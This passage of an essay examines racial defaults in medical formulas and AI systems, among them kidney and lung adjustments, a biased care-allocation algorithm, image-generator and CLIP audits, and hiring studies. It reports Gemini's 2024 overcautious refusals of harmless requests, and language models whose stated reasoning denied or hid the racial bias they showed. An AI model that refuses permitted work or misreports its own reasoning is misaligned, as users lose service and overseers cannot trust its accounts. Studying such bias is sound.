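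A gain of 1.7 years is much longer than the estimated half-year delay. One possible reason is that the correction is backdated to an old test, so it can also restore time a patient lost because no doctor had yet referred her for a transplant. The people who received corrections were also not a random sample of Black kidney patients.

Transplant rates for other candidates didn't fall. Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, reports that an editorial published with the study described this as "debunking faulty zero-sum concerns". That goes too far, because if a hospital has one kidney and moves one patient ahead of another, the second patient waits longer. Khazanchi himself cautioned that more kidneys may have become available, in which case other patients could keep their old transplant rate and still get fewer kidneys than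 they would have without the policy. A fair correction can be justified even if it makes other patients wait longer, since those patients had been ahead partly because of the race term.

Many eligible patients received no time back. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one center received it, while 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed. Jesse Schold, who studied the policy's first year, found that the share of patients with corrections varied between centers. He told Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy*, that patients with better access to care had probably had more blood tests and so had more old results to submit. Patients whose kidneys failed before they saw a specialist have no old results that could move them up the waiting list.

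### Lung function

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. In *Breathing Race into the Machine* (2014), Lundy Braun, a scholar of race and medicine, traced adjusting the results for race back to slavery. Samuel Cartwright, a Southern physician who defended slavery, used the instrument in the 1850s and put Black people's lung capacity about a fifth below white people's. Later researchers reported similar differences, often without considering how the people they tested had lived and worked, and manufacturers eventually built race adjustments into the machines.

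Unlike the kidney multiplier, the adjustment changes only what counts as normal, since the spirometer measures the volume of air directly. Suppose the expected capacity is 5 liters for a white man and 4.25 for a Black man of the same age and height, and a compensation scheme treats anything below 75 percent of the expected value as an impairment. A Black worker who can blow out 3.4 liters is at 80 percent of his expected value and gets no payment. With a single standard of 4.7 liters for everyone, he is at 72 percent and qualifies. A white worker who can blow out 3.7 liters qualifies under the race-based standard, at 74 percent, but not under the single standard, at 79 percent.

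A race-neutral standard can also hurt the Black worker, because an employer may reject him for a job that requires healthy lungs, or a surgeon may decide he is too frail for an operation. No measurement can settle which standard is right. If healthy Black people have smaller lungs on average than white people because of body proportions, a separate standard may be reasonable, but if the cause is poverty and bad air, a separate standard treats damaged lungs as normal.

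In a guide for hospitals, the Digital Medicine Society, a professional group, blames race-based tools on medicine's habit of treating "white bodies as the default". In the compensation example, though, the Black worker would be better off under the white standard, because the scheme uses a lower normal lung function for Black workers. The guide is right that such formulas set Black patients apart, but the harm here comes from applying a separate standard to them.

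The American Thoracic Society has moved its recommendations away from race-based standards, after lobbying by CERCA, a New York City coalition against racism in clinical formulas. Hospitals have been slower to change. In 2024, five of the eight institutions in the coalition's program that chose to work on lung tests were still at the planning stage. In *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025) called for an end to race-based evaluation of work-related lung damage. They noted that since May 2025 federal rules have required health care providers to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination caused by such tools.

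KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have dropped race-based tools. However, the trade magazine *For The Record* cites a study which found that only seven of the 48 clinical calculators it identified had been changed to exclude race.

### An algorithm that left race out

A formula that leaves out race can still treat patients unequally. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Its developers had deliberately excluded race. The researchers compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile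 qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had worse diabetes, higher blood pressure, poorer kidney function and more anemia, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses could not fully explain the gap.

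This happened because the developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but trained the program to predict the next year's medical costs. The program was fair when judged on costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less. If a white patient's care will cost $10,000 and an equally ill Black patient's will cost $8,200, a perfect forecast of cost puts the white patient first.

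The best-known figure from the study is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers got it from a simulation in which they replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. A hospital can't do this in advance because it has to predict who will be ill. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new programs on the hospital's data, the Black share was 14.1 percent for the program trained to predict cost and 26.7 percent for the one trained to predict active chronic conditions. This near doubling is a better guide to what changing the target would achieve.

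The illness program was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which would matter to a health system that mainly wants to find them. The patients it chose accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, against 16.5 percent for those chosen by the cost program. Doctors' judgment had corrected little of the racial bias. The patients enrolled were 19.2 percent Black, while choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent.

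The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then tried having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the difference by 84 percent, to 7,758.

### Benjamin's reading

*Science* published the study with a commentary by Benjamin, *Assessing Risk, Automating Racism*. She praised the researchers for finding the exact mechanism and presented the program as an example of the New Jim Code. To show the connection with older discrimination, she imagined such a tool assessing Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with cancer in 1951. In this scenario, the tool underestimates her needs because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the hospital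 discharges her and she dies. The real Lacks died after treatment in a segregated ward. The comparison makes the history vivid but exaggerates what the program did. The program selected people for additional support and did not decide whether to treat cancer or send anyone home.

Benjamin also criticized the study's language. Obermeyer and colleagues had written that "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health care system reduced their use of care. She replied that the cause was racism, and that Black patients do not cost less so much as they are "valued less". Others wrote that Black patients lacked trust, but she blamed the medical industry for being untrustworthy. Like Arnesen, who complained about the passive voice, she wanted writers to say who did what.

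Benjamin's wording assigns responsibility, but it goes further than the data can support. Obermeyer and colleagues listed several possible causes of the cost gap, including discrimination by doctors, poor transport, and jobs or child care that make appointments hard to keep. They also cited an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. That supports her view that the medical system, and not only poverty, is at fault, but it doesn't show how much of the $1,801 gap comes from each cause.

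### A white default or a bad measure

This case can be called a white default only in a looser sense than the kidney equation, because the program had no reference group and no race term. The problem came from the developers' assumption that spending reflects need, not from a shortage of Black patients in the data. That assumption is roughly true of people who can see a doctor whenever they are ill. White Americans are more often in that position, so the developers had in effect treated a well-served patient as typical.

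But the same program would underestimate the needs of a white farm worker who lives two hours from a clinic, and overestimate those of a Black executive whose doctor orders every available test. The program measured need badly, and this harmed Black patients as a group because they had received less care for the same illnesses. This fits Benjamin's idea of default discrimination, but gives little support to the narrower claim that the developers took white people as the standard. To separate the effects of access and race, researchers could compare Black and white patients who have the same illnesses, income and distance from a doctor. If the cost gap disappeared, access would be the better explanation, and if it remained, race would matter in its own right.

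The right fix depends on the source of the bias. When a dataset has too few Black faces, adding more is a sensible first step. Here, more records from Black patients would only help the program predict their lower costs more accurately, and adding race as an input could do the same. Having the program predict illness instead of cost removed most of the bias without either change. The program would still rely on diagnoses, which require seeing a doctor, so it could miss people whose illnesses nobody has recorded.

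Benjamin wanted a larger change. If hospitals and insurers valued Black patients more, she wrote, those patients would not "cost less" and the original program might work similarly for everyone. She is right that a new target leaves the unequal spending in place. But a new target can be introduced much sooner, and it would reduce some of that inequality by directing nurses and extra appointments to sicker Black patients.

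## The person an AI model produces when no race is given

Obermeyer and colleagues could check a hospital program's scores against patients' actual illnesses, but no such check exists for a picture of "a person".

### Why people picture the machine itself as white

In *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) argue that people in the English-speaking West imagine intelligent machines as white. In April 2020 they searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence", using a browser that hid their location and search history. The few human hands and humanoid robots among the top results were all white, and adding "robot" to the search strengthened the pattern. In films, white actors play the Terminator and the android Ava in *Ex Machina*, and a white actor voices the computer HAL in *2001*.

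The robots are weaker evidence than the actors because refrigerators are also white. Cave and Dihal cite an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recolored pictures of a small robot to match the skin of Black and white people in stock photographs. Between 53 and 70 percent of participants gave the robot the matching race, and only 7 to 20 percent answered that race did not apply. The experiment shows that people will assign a race to a machine whose color suggests skin, but it doesn't show that they see glossy white plastic the same way.

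Cave and Dihal offer three explanations. The first, which comes from Dyer, is that designers who think of white people as just people will make a humanlike machine white without noticing. They consider this insufficient because white writers have often given aliens another race, as with Ming the Merciless, the *Flash Gordon* villain who is an East Asian stereotype. Their second explanation is that Western culture has long credited white people with intelligence, professional skill and power, so audiences expect a machine with those qualities to look white. They also suggest that white robots let advertisers picture a life of ease without the women of color who now do much of the domestic work.

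Together, the explanations cover almost any case. They can account for a white robot lawyer because people picture lawyers as white, and for a white robot maid because real maids often are not white. Cave and Dihal describe their method as qualitative and ask for further research. Researchers could count robots in films by job and race to see whether the menial ones are white as often as the brilliant ones.

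Park (2021) responded in *More than Skin Deep* that an account of whiteness in AI also has to consider gender and the different forms whiteness takes. Cave and Dihal answered in *Race and AI* that portrayals can be varied without being diverse, because white machines get a wide range of roles while others get a few stereotyped ones. In *Ex Machina*, for example, the Asian android Kyoko is a servant who never speaks.

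They also suggest that these portrayals may discourage employers from hiring people of color for technology jobs, place machines above them in a social hierarchy, and focus public concern on white professionals whose jobs are at risk. They have not measured these effects.

### How an image model fills in what the prompt leaves out

Developers train an image generator on a vast number of captioned pictures. In the most common method, they add random noise to each picture and adjust the model until it can predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time, using the prompt in place of a caption.

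The prompt "a person" doesn't specify a skin color, but a realistic face has to have one, so the model supplies one that fits its training pictures. If 70 percent of the training pictures captioned "person" show white people, a model that copied its data faithfully would generate a picture of a white person about 70 percent of the time.

Many generators exaggerate such a tendency, because users like pictures that fit the prompt closely. At each step, the program predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and then combines the two:

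prediction = without + *w* × (with − without).

When *w* is above 1, the program exaggerates whatever the prompt makes more likely. In an idealized model, if white people appear in half of all the training pictures of people but in 70 percent of those captioned "person", the prompt's odds of producing a white person start at 7 to 3, and the program raises them to the power *w*. With *w* at 4, an ordinary setting, the odds become about 30 to 1, and 97 percent of the pictures show a white person. Real generators don't follow this formula exactly, but it shows how a moderate imbalance in the data can lead to nearly uniform output.

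In some products, a language model also rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) treats this rewriting as a separate source of defaults, and measures how much more detail the rewriter adds when a prompt names a country than when it names none. A company can use the same step to add words such as "diverse" without the user seeing them.

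### Measuring the unmarked face in CLIP

CLIP, the model that treated men as the default in Sony's tests, converts a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the English-language internet, so that a picture and its caption would get similar lists. Researchers can therefore test which of several captions it scores as the best fit for a face.

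Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP had learned to treat white people as unmarked. They scored 86,744 face pictures, from a dataset with seven racial or ethnic groups, against "a photo of a person" and against labels that named a race, such as "a photo of a Black person". They counted a face as unmarked if "a photo of a person" scored highest.

CLIP ranked the plain label first for 47.9 percent of white faces, just under 17 percent of Middle Eastern faces, and 5 percent or fewer of the faces in each of the other five groups. Gender and age showed similar patterns. CLIP ranked the plain label above the gender labels for 26.7 percent of men and 15.2 percent of women. It usually ranked the plain label above the age labels for people in their thirties, but seldom for people over 70.

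The likely cause is the way people write captions. If they caption a photograph of a Black man "a Black man laughing" and one of a white man "a man laughing", a model trained on those captions will learn to associate the word "man" with white faces. OpenAI has not released the training data, so nobody outside the company can check.

In a different test, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) morphed a Black man's face into a white man's in 21 steps. CLIP's score for the "Black" label changed, while its scores for "white" and "person" stayed almost flat and almost equal, so it had learned to respond to "white" much as it responded to a word with no racial content. Banaji had earlier helped to show that Americans associate "American" with white faces.

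A later paper, *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), compared only two labels at a time and found a less striking result. "A photo of a person" scored higher than "a photo of a white person" for 51, 54 and 33 percent of the white faces in its three datasets. The paper still concludes that white is CLIP's default race, because the racial label scored higher for Black and Asian faces. But this default is only a relative difference between groups, since the racial label also scored higher for many white faces.

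### What image generators produced in 2026

Balestri audited Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 by having each model produce 400 pictures for each of four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) asked four versions of the open-source generator Stable Diffusion for people in 20 occupations, using five wordings for each occupation, and collected 8,000 pictures. Both studies used the program DeepFace to label the faces. The table gives the percentage of pictures that received each label.

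| Label | Gemini | GPT | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9 | 96.9 | 59.1 |
| Asian | 0.0 | 0.4 | 15.7 |
| Black | 0.0 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| Latino or Hispanic | 2.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Indian | not listed | not listed | 0.7 |

The difference between the commercial and open-source models may come largely from the prompts. "A mechanic at work" matches a narrower set of training pictures than "a person" does, and different occupations skew the images toward different racial groups. White faces made up 46.8 percent of the social workers Stable Diffusion generated and 68.8 percent of the judges.

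The share of white faces was slightly higher in newer versions of Stable Diffusion, rising from 56.7 percent in version 1.5 to 62.0 percent in version 3 Medium. With 2,000 pictures per version, chance alone would seldom produce a rise that large. But all four versions are older models, so the trend is weak evidence about the generators companies now sell.

The two commercial models had the same racial default but opposite gender defaults. Balestri found that 93.7 percent of Gemini's people looked like women and 70.6 percent of GPT's looked like men. With GPT, "a human being" gave men 99.2 percent of the time, but "someone" gave women 72.5 percent of the time. The companies' choices of data, training and prompt handling must have contributed to these defaults, because the two models should not have differed so much if they simply reflected the world, or even the internet.

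### The same figure against different baselines

Stable Diffusion's figure of 59.1 percent white is close to the share in the United States, where non-Hispanic white people make up about 58 percent of the population. It is about four times the share worldwide, where perhaps 15 percent of people would count as white by American standards. The figures for other groups match neither population. About a fifth of Americans are Hispanic, compared with 6.0 percent of the pictures. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, but only 0.7 percent of the faces were labeled "Indian".

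Whether a generator overrepresents white people can also depend on the occupation. About three quarters of American federal judges are white, so a generator whose judges are 68.8 percent white underrepresents white judges. Gupta and Brown made such comparisons for gender and found that women were 48 percent of American scientists but only 1 to 18 percent of the scientists in the pictures, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. They left the racial comparison to later work, so their study can't establish whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the share of white people in any job.

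The commercial models overrepresent white people by any of these baselines. If Gemini and GPT had matched the American population, about 670 of each model's 1,600 pictures would have shown someone other than a non-Hispanic white person. DeepFace classified only 65 of Gemini's pictures and 50 of GPT's as anything other than white. Both companies sell their models worldwide, but these proportions would fit a country like Poland or Iceland.

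The right baseline depends on the use. A publisher illustrating a history of the Norwegian fishing industry needs different images from one preparing a biology textbook for Nigerian schools. When a user asks only for a "person", the company has no such context, and choosing to match the population of the United States favors American customers. One user who receives one white face has little to complain about, but the skew matters because millions of people get the same result.

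### Reading race from a picture of nobody

*Gender Shades* used the faces of real politicians, but the people in generated pictures don't exist, so nobody can ask how they identify. "White" means only that a program rated the face as similar to faces that someone had labeled white. Even for the dataset that Wolfe and Caliskan used, which showed real people, paid online workers guessed each person's race.

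DeepFace may misclassify generated faces because its developers trained it mainly on real photographs. Gupta and Brown checked its gender labels for 50 pictures by hand and agreed with 48, but they did not check its racial labels. Balestri treats the racial labels as rough proxies and measured skin color separately. Nearly 90 percent of GPT's faces fell into the two lightest types on the Fitzpatrick scale. Gemini's were darker, averaging about 5 out of 10 on the Monk scale for the prompt "a person", although DeepFace labeled almost all of them white. Makeup and warm lighting may partly explain this mismatch, and many viewers might have called some of the faces Latino or Middle Eastern.

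Such errors could not plausibly account for most of the 96 percent figure. If DeepFace had mislabeled half of Gemini's Latino and Middle Eastern faces as white, the true white share would still be about 92 percent. The rise from 56.7 to 62.0 percent across Stable Diffusion's versions is less certain, because a change in lighting style between versions could shift the labels by several percentage points.

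The choice of tool also affects comparisons between pictures. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) used CLIP to compare Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" with its pictures of people from particular continents and countries. According to Balestri's summary, the pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men. The researchers defended using CLIP by arguing that Stable Diffusion relies on the same representations. But CLIP already links "person" with white men, so some of the resemblance may come from CLIP rather than from the pictures.

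### When the prompt contradicts the default

The default would be a minor inconvenience if users could always override it by naming another race. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such requests work in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, using sets of three prompts that described the same scene. In one set, the first prompt was "a person sprinting on a track field". The second replaced "a person" with "a Black person", which agrees with a stereotype, and the third used "a white person", which contradicts it.

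Qwen-Image, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, drew the stereotype in 52 percent of the neutral pictures and its opposite in 5 percent. Where all three neutral pictures of a scene showed the stereotype, the model followed 97 percent of the requests that matched the stereotype but only 54 percent of those that contradicted it. The stereotype still appeared in 31 percent of the pictures that should have contradicted it. The model drew a man every time it was asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

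These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers kept 1,831 of 4,705 scenes on the basis that Qwen-Image leaned toward a stereotype in them. The scenes also cover gender, religion, profession and other traits as well as race, and the default in the running example is Black, not white. The benchmark does show that a strong default can override an explicit instruction. The same pattern appeared in Stable Diffusion 3, which the researchers had not used to choose the scenes.

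When the prompt described a bride in a wedding dress and her groom at an outdoor wedding, without mentioning race, all four image generators that Dai and colleagues tried drew a white couple, including the Chinese model Qwen-Image. Face recognition programs from China often had the lowest error rates on Chinese faces, so if image generators also favored the majority where they were developed, Qwen-Image would be expected to draw a Chinese couple. An image generator that learns from captions on the web may instead adopt the web's defaults, wherever its developers live. One scene isn't enough to establish this, especially one with a white wedding dress, but it would be easy to test more.

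### When a language model discounts what a Black person reports

Text alone can treat white people as the default. *Marked Personas* (2023) analyzes descriptions of imaginary people written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The distinctive words for white people were mostly plain physical ones, such as "blue" and "blonde". Those for other groups included "petite" and "colorful", which imply a comparison with someone else, and Black women were often described as "strong" and "resilient". These words are flattering, so a test for insults alone would miss the difference.

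Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, studied a case where the difference has a measurable harmful effect. "Invisibilization" is a Latin American term for leaving Black and Indigenous people out of the categories used to count a society's members. The researchers gave language models a game with two urns, one holding mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. Another participant draws a chip and reports its color, and the model has to estimate which urn it came from. The reports are true 80 percent of the time, but the model isn't given that figure and must first state its own estimate of the participant's reliability.

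A report with a reliability of 0.5 is uninformative. Suppose that 70 percent of the chips in the red urn and 30 percent of the chips in the blue urn are red, and that a chip is equally likely to come from either urn. A report of "red" with a reliability of 0.8 raises the chance that the chip came from the red urn from 50 to 62 percent. With a reliability of 0.5, the chance stays at 50 percent.

One configuration, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna with a high reasoning setting, answered exactly 0.5 for 46 percent of participants described as Black and 9 percent of those described as white. Its other answers averaged slightly higher for Black participants, at 0.85, than for white participants, at 0.81. An audit that left out the 0.5 answers would therefore find a small bias in favor of Black people. Across all sessions, the average was 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants.

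Participants with no description got 0.5 in 13 percent of sessions, so calling someone white made little difference, but calling them Black made a large one. This is close to what markedness predicts, but the cause seems to be training meant to prevent discrimination. The model's output often stated that it was not taking the participant's race into account, and then it ignored the participant. The effect also depended on vocabulary. In English, 65 percent of the model's explanations for ignoring a Black participant mentioned identity. In Spanish, none did when the word was *negro*, but 70 percent did when it was *afrodescendiente*.

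The gap of 46 to 9 was the widest in ten configurations. A larger OpenAI model ignored white participants more often, and Anthropic's Opus 5 never ignored anyone. Telling a model to disregard the description made matters worse, because it then ignored most participants of every kind. But when Arnold and colleagues had models play twelve rounds and told them after each one whether the report had been true, the racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 in four of five configurations.

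### Hiring tests point in both directions

The callback experiment that Benjamin cites, in which employers favored white-sounding names, has become a standard test for language models. Researchers submit the same résumé under different names and compare the results.

An early audit by Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that résumé searches favored white-associated names in 85 percent of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). The audit tested embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and rank candidates by similarity. The 85 percent figure measures how often white-associated names were favored, not how strongly.

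Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found instead that chatbots, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could favor Black job candidates over white ones and women over men. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the models treated candidates almost equally. But when the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in that direction. Removing names was not enough to prevent the bias, since a model could infer race from membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

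Karvonen and Marks got better results by editing the models' internal activity. They averaged this activity separately for text about Black people and text about white people, found the direction in which the two averages differed, and set the activity for every candidate to the midpoint along that direction. This brought the gap below 2.5 points in every case, with little loss in the models' general ability.

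The age of the model may explain some of the disagreement. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 chatbots 24,024 pairs of matched candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. That is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names, slightly more than the 1.6 points found among large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results could be due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

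Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' training replaced one bias in the newer models with another, then moved the models toward neutrality. The three OpenAI models they compare, from 2023, 2024 and 2026, fit that account well, but one model from 2023 can't represent all the models of its generation. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models may also have had less of the training that teaches chatbots to avoid discrimination, which would explain why their results look more like GPT-3.5's. To confirm the cause, someone would have to train two versions of the same model, one with that training and one without, and give both the same résumés.

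The most recent evidence suggests that effects this small depend heavily on the test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who published their plan in advance. They compared hiring, lending and medical triage applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Asking the model to rate candidates instead of ranking them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

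An average difference of zero can hide unequal treatment. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analyzed nearly a million résumé summaries from four models. When the applicant's name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed much the same, but the praise and criticism varied, mostly in extreme cases. The variation went both ways, so it largely canceled out in the averages. An individual applicant could still lose an interview because of it.

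Most of these studies do not strictly test for a default, because they only compare Black names with white ones. If a model treated white as the default, it should rate a résumé with no name the same as one with a white name and differently from one with a Black name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) includes nameless résumés, and its results do not show this pattern. Some models rated résumés with racially distinctive names lower than nameless ones, while others rated them higher. One version of ChatGPT raised its rating of an underqualified résumé only when the name was Black.

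The evidence on hiring does not support the claim that recent chatbots have a general white default, but it does support testing each product in the form an employer will use. If interview rates differ by two percentage points, one group gets 2,000 fewer interviews for every 100,000 applicants from each group, and the people reviewing the system's recommendations may not correct the gap. In an experiment that *Linguistic Triggers* also describes, 528 participants followed a biased system's recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The court has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated.

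### Gemini's failed correction

Google's attempt to correct the image default in early 2024 is the best-known failure of this kind. Users who asked its Gemini chatbot for a German soldier in 1943 got pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for popes, Vikings and the American founders gave similar results, and some users reported that Gemini refused to draw white people even when asked to. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

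Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the next day that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for someone walking a dog probably don't want to see people of only one ethnicity. The tuning had not allowed for prompts where showing a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

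Raghavan's reasoning about the dog walker was sound. The mistake was applying the same correction to prompts that leave race open and to prompts whose historical setting determines it. Dai and colleagues had a related difficulty reducing stereotypes in Qwen-Image. When they had a language model rewrite prompts to be less stereotypical, the images scored slightly worse on a combined measure of bias and faithfulness to the prompt. The method worked much better when they told the language model which stereotype each prompt was likely to evoke, but a company can't supply that information by hand for every prompt its users might write.

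Google let users generate pictures of people again later in 2024, starting with some paying customers. In Balestri's January 2026 audit, Google's image model made 1,600 attempts without producing anyone DeepFace labeled Black. Google may have weakened the correction after the scandal, or the newer model may never have had one. Either way, customers who asked for "a person" got a narrower range than Google had said they would want.

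### The executive order and a rival view of neutrality

The Gemini pictures were later used as evidence in American politics. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It cites a model that changed the race of popes, Vikings and the founders, and it directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy, including historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the practices it objects to.

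The order's supporters and critics agree on more than the slogan suggests. Few people who object to a white default want a model to depict a Black soldier in Hitler's army, and a hiring model that favors Black applicants breaks the rule of equal treatment that both sides invoke. The order covers only the models the government buys, although a company may prefer to sell everyone the same model.

They disagree about prompts such as "a person", where no historical fact decides the answer. Engineers shape a model's output when they choose the training pictures and the strength of the guidance. This includes the output before anyone adjusts it for diversity, which someone who shares the order's view would consider neutral. One company's choices led to 99 percent men for "a human being", while another's led to 86 percent women.

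Because of the word "intentionally" in the order, a developer who deliberately broadens the range of faces without telling users risks violating it, while one who never checks the range and ships a model that draws white people 96 times out of 100 does not. The second developer is therefore the safer supplier under the order, although Benjamin would judge both by what their products do.

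## How algorithmic fairness research took up the critique

Researchers in algorithmic fairness mainly design ways to measure how products affect different groups. This branch of computer science grew quickly after ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS in 2016, and some of its researchers have since applied the critique of racial defaults to their own field.

### Race as a column in a table

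A typical study starts from a table with one row for each person, as Benthall and Haynes (2018) explain in *Racial categories in machine learning*. Most columns hold facts that a program may use for prediction, such as income. One column holds the outcome, such as whether the person repaid a loan. Another, which researchers usually call *A*, holds race, often as 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The researcher trains the program and compares its decisions for the two groups.

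Researchers have defined fairness in several ways. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for loans, and 80 of the white applicants and 60 of the Black applicants would repay. A program approves 80 white applicants, 72 of whom would repay, and 60 Black applicants, 54 of whom would repay. The program satisfies equality of opportunity because it approves 90 percent of the people in each group who would repay. It fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Researchers have proved that no program can satisfy all the common definitions at once when the groups' repayment rates differ, so someone has to choose among them.

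Neither definition takes into account why fewer Black applicants would repay. Both also give the same result if the analyst swaps the group labels 0 and 1, so the arithmetic doesn't reflect which group has held power over the other. Despite this symmetry, a white default can still enter when an analyst decides which groups to compare, and with whom.

### Where a white baseline can hide

One common measure is the ratio of two groups' selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Suppose 100 white, 100 Asian and 100 Black people apply for a job, and a screening program selects 50, 60 and 45 of them. The program passes if Black applicants are compared with white applicants (a ratio of 0.90) but fails if they are compared with Asian applicants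 (0.75).

| Comparison | Rates | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black with white | 45 ÷ 50 | 0.90 | passes |
| Black with Asian (highest) | 45 ÷ 60 | 0.75 | fails |
| White with Asian (highest) | 50 ÷ 60 | 0.83 | passes |
| Everyone else with white | 52.5 ÷ 50 | 1.05 | passes |

The guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest rate, so this program fails, but it would pass if an analyst always compared other groups with white applicants. Changing the baseline can reverse the verdict here, unlike in a regression formula, because the analyst checks the ratio against a fixed cutoff. Merging the Black and Asian applicants hides the problem and makes the program seem to favor people who aren't white.

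Two widely used free toolkits treat the baseline differently. In IBM's AI Fairness 360, the user names a "privileged" group, and the toolkit divides the other group's selection rate by that group's rate. When it loads a well-known set of US census records, it makes "White" the privileged race by default and merges all other races into one group. Unless the user changes this setting, the result is the comparison in the last row of the table. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, divides the lowest rate by the highest by default, so it needs no privileged group.

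A white baseline is sometimes the right one. If the question is whether an employer prefers white applicants to Black ones, the Asian rate is irrelevant. The highest rate can also be a poor standard when it belongs to a tiny group. If three of four Native Hawaiian applicants were hired, the white rate would be only 0.67 times theirs and would fail the test because of four people. An analyst can reasonably choose any of these baselines, but should say which one and check whether the others change the result.

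### Race as a relation

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, traced the field's problems to a more basic assumption, that a person's race is an attribute that stays fixed across datasets. The four researchers, then at Google, argued that race is relational, meaning that it depends on how people and institutions classify a person in relation to others, and can change with who is classifying and for what purpose.

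Their best example is the field's most famous dataset, in which ProPublica's reporters took each COMPAS defendant's race from the records of the Broward County Sheriff's Office. One of the reporters, Jeff Larson, told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the office had decided it. A deputy might have looked at the defendant, asked him, or copied an older record. The office also counted "Hispanic" as a race, whereas the US Census treated it as an ethnicity that people of any race can have. About 700 publications had cited the ProPublica article by then, but researchers debated the risk scores and gave little attention to where the racial labels came from.

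The sociologist Wendy Roth distinguishes several meanings that "race" can have in a study. Hanna and colleagues adapted her list for fairness research, matching each meaning to the questions it suits.

| Meaning of "race" | Usual measurement | Suitable for studying |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Open question about how people see themselves | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | Box checked on a form | Population change, disease rates |
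| Observed race | Judgment by an interviewer | Racial profiling, discrimination at work |
| Reflected race | Question about what others assume | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin color, hair, facial features | Discrimination, health care |

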